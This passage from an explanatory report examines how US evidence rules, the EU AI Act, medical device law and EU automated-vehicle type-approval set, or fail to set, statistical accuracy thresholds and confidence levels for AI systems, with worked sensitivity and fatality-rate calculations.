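Rule 702 applies when an expert presents the software's output, as in Gissantaner's case. It may not apply when a lay witness does. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, and he argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

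Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The law firm Proskauer reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department opposed.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated", taken literally, would include a computer printout. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's written reply that "the status quo already allows this".

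Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. One witness searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none (testimony in hearing packet, U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the search covered only generative AI, and older tools such as facial recognition raise the same problem.

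In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but it revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as validation tests that show "a low rate of error". The draft doesn't define "low" with a figure or require a confidence bound. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, which is much the same as what Neff asked about STRmix.

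As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force, and the revised version would need another round of public comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that no version could take effect for more than three years.

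## The EU AI Act: testing against "probabilistic thresholds"

The revised draft of Rule 707 would let an American judge rely on tests that show "a low rate of error", but sets no figure for "low". The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already contains a similar requirement. Companies must test certain AI systems against "probabilistic thresholds" before selling them. The Act does not define the term, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

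The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Many AI medical devices fall into this second group. For example, a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, like the one the FDA authorised in 2018, must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law.

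The high-risk rules are law but do not apply yet. After a postponement in 2026, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### What the provider has to show

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 9, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to run a risk management process. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures against them, and takes account of what it learns from monitoring after sale. For the retinal program, the risks include missed disease and false alarms. Foreseeable misuse might include a clinic running the program on people who have already had laser treatment, if the provider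 never tested it on them.

The risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who decides this or on what scale, so in practice the provider decides first and then has to defend its decision.

The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" (Article 9(8), in the European Commission's *Article 9*). Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

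None of these articles sets a confidence level, a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate, and neither does the rest of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces. The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" is also ambiguous. It could mean a limit on a rate, such as missing no more than 15 percent of people with the disease, or a limit combined with a confidence level, as in the FDA's rules for glucose monitors. It could also mean the cut-off inside the program, since many classifiers calculate a score between 0 and 1 and flag everyone above a chosen value. Testing "against" a threshold suggests a pass mark more than an internal cut-off, but the wording doesn't specify whether the point estimate or a confidence bound has to pass.

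### Six pass marks for one result

Suppose the provider tests the retinal program on 300 people who have the disease, and the program flags 264 of them, an observed sensitivity of 88 percent. The table shows how the program would do under six rules that the provider might have set before the test.

| Rule fixed before the test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Observed sensitivity is at least 85% | 88.0% | Pass |
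| Observed sensitivity is at least 90% | 88.0% | Fail |
| One-sided 90% confidence bound is above 85% | 85.2% | Pass |
| One-sided 95% confidence bound is above 85% | 84.5% | Fail |
| One-sided 97.5% confidence bound is above 80% | 83.8% | Pass |
| Posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 85% is at least 95% (uniform prior) | 92% | Fail |

A provider could defend any of these rules as appropriate. The thresholds must be "prior defined", so the provider can't lower them after seeing the result. But it can set them low at the start, and if it has already run internal tests, it knows roughly what its program will score. The Act also allows testing at any time during development and does not limit the number of attempts. The main safeguard is the technical file, which must contain test logs and dated, signed reports. An assessor can use these to check whether the provider set the thresholds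 before the test and how many tests it ran.

The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. The share of correct answers can be high even if a program misses every case it is meant to catch, as with the AI grader that approved everything. The Commission anticipated this in its 2023 request for technical standards, which uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs its task and treats the share of correct answers as only one way to measure that. The technical file must also explain why the chosen metrics suit the system.

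The declared figure can also mislead, because a sensitivity of 88 percent could come from testing 25 diseased patients or 2,500. Unlike the US rules for retinal software, the Act does not require the provider to state a confidence interval with the figure.

### Who checks the provider's choice

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment that a system needs before sale. For most Annex III systems, the provider does it alone. A company that sells a hiring program, for example, chooses the metric and threshold, runs the test, judges the result and signs a declaration that the program complies. National authorities can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to approve the program before it is sold.

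Systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data face a stricter rule. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

AI systems in products such as medical devices follow the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For the retinal program, this means assessment by a notified body. Under the Act, that body may demand access to the training and test data and require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is still not satisfied, it must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate. A notified body could therefore refuse a threshold it considered too low, or require a larger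 study.

These powers limit the provider's choice of threshold more than the text of Article 9 suggests, but thresholds can still vary. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, and one body might accept a point estimate of 85 percent while another would require a confidence bound. Agreed technical standards would reduce such differences.

### Standards that do not exist yet

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits its reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they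 show otherwise. A provider may use another method but has to justify it.

The presumption could give "appropriate" accuracy a more definite meaning. If a standard required a one-sided 95 percent bound, most providers would probably report one, because otherwise they would have to defend the omission. But the presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard explains how to measure sensitivity but sets no minimum, a provider could follow it, find a sensitivity of 60 percent, and still have to show that 60 percent is appropriate.

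In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. So far, one harmonised standard is available, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work and keeps its records. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard can help show that a company has a procedure for choosing thresholds, but not that a particular threshold is good enough.

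The work on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists three parts of a planned "trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for separate parts on accuracy and robustness. By then, member countries were already reviewing other drafts. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), both entered the formal comment stage, called the enquiry, in May.

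StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the accuracy draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The summary does not mention confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty. A standard for every sector could reasonably require them but is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for retinal screening. The same committee is drafting a standard on evaluating computer vision systems, which may be more relevant to a program that analyses photographs.

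The accuracy part may not be ready in time. In October 2025 the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), were about to start the enquiry on the quality management standard, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal about a year later. At the same pace, the accuracy part would have to reach enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready for Annex III systems, and by August 2027 for medical devices. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have exceptionally allowed AI standards to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version. If the accuracy part skips that vote, an objection to how it handles statistical uncertainty might not change the text until the second edition.

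In the meantime, ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 international technical specification for systems that sort cases into categories, offers some help. It explains how to calculate sensitivity, specificity, the area under the curve and similar measures. It also covers sources of misleading results seen in the X-ray example, such as unrepresentative data, wrong reference labels and information leaking from the training set into the test set. Its statistical chapter describes significance tests and a correction for making several comparisons at once.

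These tests are most useful for deciding whether one program is better than another. The provider of the retinal program has to show that the program is good enough, which requires a pass mark, and the specification doesn't set one. The specification also carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Portail Qualité lists as still under development a broader successor that will also cover programs that predict quantities or make recommendations.

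### The retinal program as a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, already applies to the retinal program, so its manufacturer can't wait for AI standards. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis is in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or in a higher one if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body must assess devices in all these classes, so the program will also be high-risk under the AI Act.

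The device regulation doesn't contain a minimum accuracy either. Its central test is whether the risks are "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". Diagnostic devices must also be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of that accuracy. Under Article 61, the manufacturer must "specify and justify the level of clinical evidence" needed to show that the device meets these requirements. Its clinical evaluation plan must list in advance the measures it will use to decide whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. This is similar to the AI Act's rule, adopted several years later, that thresholds must be "prior defined".

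The balance can depend heavily on where clinics will use the program. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between two settings. The standard setting has a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 90, and a more cautious setting has a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 80. If a missed case is $w$ times as bad as a false alarm, and a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the cautious setting is better when

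$$w > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{0.90-0.80}{0.94-0.88}.$$

| Share with the disease | Missed cases per 1,000 patients (standard / cautious) | False alarms per 1,000 patients (standard / cautious) | Cautious setting is better if a missed case is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 / 3 | 95 / 190 | 32 false alarms |
| 20% | 24 / 12 | 80 / 160 | 7 false alarms |

A manufacturer that considers a missed case 15 times as bad as a false alarm should use the standard setting in the first clinic and the cautious one in the second. A required sensitivity of 90 percent would force it to use the cautious setting in both. To rely on this calculation, the manufacturer has to justify its values for $w$, which is a medical and ethical judgement, and $\pi$, which it can measure.

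The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national device authorities, explained in 2020 how manufacturers should evaluate software. Its guidance, MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence into three parts:

- Valid clinical association: the program's output must correspond to a real medical condition. For retinopathy, decades of research on retinal photographs already provide most of this evidence.
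- Technical performance: the program must turn its input into the intended output accurately and reliably. The manufacturer might photograph the same eyes with several camera models and compare the results.
- Clinical performance: the output must be clinically useful for the patients it is meant for. Here the manufacturer would report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

The guidance prompts manufacturers to consider whether their data and statistical approach can support a valid conclusion, but it gives no pass mark or required confidence level. A manufacturer could justify a pass mark by comparing the program with existing care. For example, if ophthalmologists in a country detect about 75 percent of cases, a lower confidence bound above 75 percent would be a natural goal.

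The notified body then reviews the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, including whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and records its conclusions in a report. If the program passes, the manufacturer receives a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer must continue collecting clinical data, and the notified body carries out regular audits. For class IIa devices, the notified body must examine the full technical documentation of only a representative product in each category. A company with several similar products could therefore put one on the market without any outsider reading its test results.

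In June 2025, the coordination group and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance on how the device and AI laws fit together (MDCG, 2025). According to OpenRegulatory's explainer, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the AI Act does not change a product's device class, and the manufacturer can use one quality system, one technical file and one conformity assessment, as long as they fully cover both sets of requirements.

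The two tests differ even when they share one file, because the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Suppose the program detects 90 percent of cases in most patients but only 75 percent in a group that accounts for a tenth of all cases. Its overall sensitivity is 88.5 percent, and even the patients in this group are better off than with no screening, so the benefits may well outweigh the risks. Under the AI Act, the provider would also have to examine the difference as a possible bias and take appropriate measures against it.

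### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Originally, the high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gives the late standards as one of the main reasons. These are the dates that matter most for accuracy and testing:

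| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to medical devices and other products |
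| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The Omnibus largely removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Makers of AI-based machines will instead follow the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements. The Omnibus left medical devices under the high-risk rules, although the Commission had proposed similar treatment for them in December 2025, in a separate revision of the device regulations.

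However, some AI Act duties may never apply to the retinal program. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including those on thresholds and accuracy, where product law gives equal or better protection. Manufacturers could argue that the device regulation's clinical evaluation already serves the same purpose as Article 9(8). That argument would be fairly strong on thresholds but weaker on fundamental rights, which a benefit-risk assessment does not directly address.

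The Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices check the AI requirements, if an earlier review covered certain aspects of their competence. According to its preamble, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements become compulsory for devices. Notified bodies will then need a full AI Act designation, for which they must list, by code, the types of system they want to assess. The retinal program would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. If few notified bodies apply early, manufacturers could face a queue in 2028.

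A program on sale before August 2028 does not have to meet the new rules until its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then postpone improvements, even though such software usually gets better with retraining. The exception ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include a program made for a national screening service.

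### Should the law set the number?

The open wording has attracted criticism since the first draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe’s proposed AI Act* called this duty unworkable and too indeterminate, and warned that companies might "fudge" it and decide how much risk reduction was enough without a principled reason. The paper preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which tied the duty to what was reasonable.

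The final text partly meets this criticism. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it requires the provider to reduce them only as far as is technically feasible. But the retinal program must also meet the device regulation, which still requires risks to be reduced "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The criticism also applies to the word "appropriate". A company that wanted to sell its program could choose any of the three rules it passed in the table of six pass marks and write a plausible justification for calling that rule appropriate.

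*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act's approach to proportionality and to the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Whether a sensitivity of 88 percent is acceptable then depends on what 91 percent would cost. 88 percent is too low if the company could reach 91 percent by retraining on images it already owns, but it may be enough if every clinic would need a new camera. This gives "appropriate" a definite meaning without setting a fixed number, but only if someone other than the company checks the costs.

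There are good reasons not to put a single number in the Act. The Act covers products as different as exam-monitoring software and retinal screening, and the example of the two clinics shows that even one product may need different settings in different places. A number can also become outdated, since legislation changes slowly. Since the 1980s, EU product law has put general requirements in legislation and technical details in standards. The EU can set a number when it regulates one kind of product, as it has done for automated vehicles.

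Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. Vague requirements can themselves be a heavy burden for a small company. If it can't tell whether a notified body will require 100 diseased patients or 1,000, it may have to pay for the larger study or give up on the product.

Delegation also moves an important decision to organisations that voters do not control. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint about how CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant had asked the Commission about the two bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for greater openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around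 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the finished texts has also been a problem, because standards bodies usually sell them. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

The case for delegation is convincing for the level of accuracy, but much weaker for how providers report it. Every provider could state how many cases it tested, give a confidence interval, and say which threshold it set beforehand and whether the point estimate or the bound had to exceed it. These disclosures would suit a hiring program as well as a retinal one, and would take little extra work because the provider already has the data. The accuracy standard could still require them. A provider that then left out the interval could no longer rely on the presumption of conformity for its accuracy claim, and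 would have to explain the omission to its notified body or, for most Annex III systems, to any authority that asked.

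## Automated driving in the EU: one death in ten million hours

The AI Act lets each provider choose its own "probabilistic thresholds". The EU's rules for driverless vehicles do mention a number, one death in ten million hours of operation, but only in a footnote, as an example that manufacturers don't have to follow.

Vehicles also go through a different procedure, called type-approval. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own products, but a vehicle manufacturer must submit its design, known as a vehicle type, to a public authority in a member state. The manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, reads the manufacturer's documents, audits its procedures, and carries out or witnesses tests. If the results satisfy the authority, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can sell vehicles of that type.

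The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving automated driving systems. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as robotaxis), vehicles that run between two fixed points (such as trucks between depots), and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added safety rules for self-parking cars, as a step towards lifting that limit for those cars, but left the footnote unchanged.

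### What the footnote requires

Under the regulation, a driverless vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk". The risk is unreasonable if the vehicle is more dangerous overall, to its occupants and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must "define the acceptance criteria" for showing that the vehicle meets this standard, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology.

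The footnote explains how a manufacturer might use accident data. It says a rate of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, based on EU figures for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, "could be considered" as an "indicative" criterion for bringing a system to market. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the figure "merely one example". The guide isn't binding either, but an authority would find it hard to refuse approval only because a manufacturer had chosen a different criterion.

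The regulation sets no confidence level for the criterion. This matters for such a rare event because one hour of driving without a death gives a point estimate of zero, which is below $10^{-7}$. The application form has an entry for the "uncertainty of the results", but the authority has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### Proof by driving

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles meet the criterion, using only their record on the road. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the number in $T$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A record with $k$ deaths is good enough if $T$ is at least the solution of

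$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^i}{i!} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-7}.$$

The rule of three applies again if no deaths occur, so about 30 million hours of driving are needed to show that a system meets the criterion. The table also shows how long that driving would take with 1,500 vehicles on the road for 12 hours a day, and how often a system twice as safe as the criterion requires would pass.

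| Deaths allowed | Hours needed | Years for 1,500 vehicles | Chance of passing with half the permitted death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 4.6 | 22% |
| 1 | 47 million | 7.2 | 31% |
| 2 | 63 million | 9.6 | 39% |
| 12 | 194 million | 30 | 82% |

The test that allows no deaths is the shortest, but a system that is twice as safe as it needs to be would fail it almost four times out of five. A test that such a system would usually pass takes about 30 years. As with the X-ray system, the manufacturer has to decide before the test starts how many deaths the test allows.

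*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, was the first well-known statement of this problem. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By a similar calculation, a company whose cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer at all.

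Some of these numbers depend heavily on the confidence level, which is set by convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver would pass half the time.

The choice between hours and miles also affects how safe a vehicle appears. In ten million hours, a shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour covers 100 million miles, while a truck that averages 50 covers 500 million. One death in that time would put the shuttle close to the US average per mile and the truck at less than a fifth of it. Ciuffo and colleagues accept deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives, and suggest comparing each vehicle with the human-driven service it would replace, such as a robotaxi with a taxi. This is sensible, but it gives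 the manufacturer some freedom to choose the most favourable comparison.

All these calculations assume that nothing important changes during the test. The software engineer Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Driverless cars get frequent software updates, so a manufacturer that adds up hours from several versions relies on a judgement that the updates made nothing worse.

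Requiring developers to prove safety by driving before approval would therefore keep driverless vehicles off the road indefinitely, because the vehicles need approval to build up the hours. The delay could also lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that earlier use might make the cars safer sooner, but warns that the public reaction to a crash could stop the industry altogether.

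### What driverless fleets have shown

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing claims about them takes far fewer miles. The table uses the US rates that Kalra and Paddock report. The last column shows how many cases human drivers would have at those rates in 56.7 million miles, the distance covered in a large study of driverless cars.

| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a case needed to match it (95% confidence) | Expected in 56.7 million miles |
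|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 0.6 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 44 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 108 |

By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Human drivers average about one reported injury over that distance, so the record was far too short for a useful comparison. The cars also had safety drivers ready to take over.

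Google's project later became Waymo, whose researchers published the study of 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The cars had no one at the wheel. The researchers compared the crashes Waymo had to report to the US road safety regulator with human crash rates for the same cities and similar roads. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused a reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. The rate of such crashes with a reported injury was 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and the rate with an airbag deployment was 91 percent lower (76 to 98 percent).

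These differences are too large to be chance. The main doubts are about the comparison, because the researchers work for the company and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. By one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite, official US figures may miss 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries. But errors of that size could hardly account for a 96 percent reduction.

The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have less than one death in 56.7 million miles, and even a record of no deaths over that distance would rule out only death rates more than about five times the US average. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because both usually result from hard impacts. But an automated system could also have a fault that almost never matters and can kill someone when it does, such as failing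 to recognise an overturned truck at high speed. The results are also weak evidence about vehicles on other kinds of road, such as trucks driving between depots, which the EU regulation covers.

### Tests on the track

Authorities cannot measure the death rate before approval, so they rely on several other kinds of evidence, including pass-or-fail driving tests. For example, a vehicle travelling at any speed up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view.

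Another test concerns a car that cuts in front. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the moment the other car enters its lane, is more than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the hardest braking the rule assumes (6 metres per second squared), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds the system has to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the vehicle is approaching at 60 kilometres an hour faster than the other car, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The vehicle doesn't have to avoid a cut-in closer than that, because the regulation treats the collision as possibly unavoidable.

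This limit is based on physics and assumptions about braking, not accident statistics. The tests show that the vehicle can do what the rule requires, but not how reliably. The regulation doesn't say how many times to repeat them, and ten successful runs in a row would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 percent. The authority can make the tests more informative by choosing the speeds, obstacles and road layouts itself, so that the manufacturer can't prepare for one particular set.

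### Simulation and its inputs

A computer can run millions of dangerous situations without harming anyone. To turn the results into a death rate, the manufacturer needs to know how often each situation occurs on the road. If situation $i$ occurs $f_i$ times an hour and ends in a death with probability $q_i$, then

$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\, q_i.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100 hours. Three million simulated cases without a death would support an upper bound of one in a million on $q$, so the situation would contribute at most $10^{-8}$ deaths an hour, a tenth of the EU's indicative limit. But if it occurs once every 10 hours on the vehicle's routes, it could use up the whole limit. More simulation can't make up for a wrong frequency, an unrealistic pedestrian or an overlooked situation.

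The regulation doesn't let simulation replace the track and road tests, and manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical tests. They must also describe the most important uncertain values with distributions or confidence intervals, work out how those uncertainties affect the final result, and add safety margins where necessary. These fairly demanding rules are the closest the regulation comes to requiring a statistical statement, though that statement describes the simulator's accuracy more than the vehicle's safety.

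### Splitting one rare failure into two

Ciuffo and colleagues describe another way to reduce the amount of driving, by dividing a rare failure into more common ones and testing each separately. Suppose a death can happen only if both the camera and the radar miss the same hazard. If the camera misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours, and the radar independently misses one hazard in 1,000, both will miss the same one about once in ten million hours, which meets the criterion. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a camera miss would support the camera's figure, and 3,000 hazards without a radar miss would support the radar's. The manufacturer would apparently avoid almost all of the 30 million hours.

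The saving holds only if the two sensors fail independently. If just 1 percent of the camera's misses happen in heavy spray that also blinds the radar, the two will fail together about 11 times as often as the criterion allows. To rule this out by observation, the manufacturer would have to see the radar succeed in 3,000 consecutive camera misses. At one camera miss per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours. Engineers can shorten this by covering the camera or testing in artificial rain, but then they have to judge whether they have tried every condition that could affect both sensors.

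### Audits and the safety argument

The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, testing changes, training staff and dealing with problems after sale. The system's certificate lasts up to three years. The audit does not produce a failure rate, but it covers things that show up in crash statistics only after people have been hurt, such as whether engineers investigate near misses.

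The manufacturer then has to explain, in a structured argument that engineers call a safety case, how all the evidence supports the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. The authority uses spot checks to confirm that the reasoning is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has carried out the measures it describes. It also checks that the planned tests cover a reasonable range of situations and that the manufacturer completed those tests.

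The argument must show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement catches weaknesses that a good overall average would hide, such as poor driving around cyclists. But each scenario has only a share of the data, like a patient subgroup in a device trial, so expert judgement has to fill most of the gaps. Ciuffo and colleagues explicitly allow expert judgement when accident data is too coarse, and recommend combining the probabilities with qualitative arguments because each covers only part of the risk.

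Approval therefore means that the authority found the argument convincing. A manufacturer can choose a death rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour as its criterion and get approval without anyone having shown with 95 percent confidence that the system meets it.

### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and other important safety problems within a month. Every year it must send the authority aggregate figures per hour or kilometre and show that they are consistent with the safety level it claimed before approval.

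These reports are the only part of the process that can eventually produce a direct estimate of the death rate, but they are a weak check for small fleets. If 100 vehicles each drive 12 hours a day, a system five times as deadly as the criterion would still have an 80 percent chance of a year without a death. With 1,500 vehicles, that chance falls to about 4 percent, but a system twice as deadly as the criterion would still have a 27 percent chance. The regulation has good reason to require reports on injuries and near misses as well, because they give an earlier warning.

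### The careful and competent driver

The EU definition of unreasonable risk compares a driverless vehicle with manually driven ones as they are, including those with drunk or exhausted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The difference could be large. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol alone was involved in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, although it didn't necessarily cause them all.

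The British standard is harder to turn into a number, because crash records don't separate careful drivers from the rest. If careful drivers had half the average US death rate, the distance a system would need to drive without a death would double from 275 million to 550 million miles, but nobody knows the right fraction. The two laws also differ less than they seem to, because under the EU regulation, manufacturers should consider data on careful and competent driving where it exists. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could make up for missing data by choosing a stricter criterion than the average.

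A planned United Nations regulation takes an approach similar to Britain's. An automated system would have to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a companion text, a global technical regulation, as relying on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

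The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. The formal procedure for the UN regulation takes longer, because a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

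Countries were still discussing how to apply the standard after the vote. In May, the United Kingdom had proposed guidance that would require manufacturers to explain how they work out what a careful and competent driver would achieve. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a good driver or assess whether the system behaves as a good driver would. Either method can show that the vehicle brakes in time when a child runs into the road, but neither gives a death rate. The guidance was still under revision in September.

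## Impact assessments: New York's hiring audits and Canada's federal questionnaire

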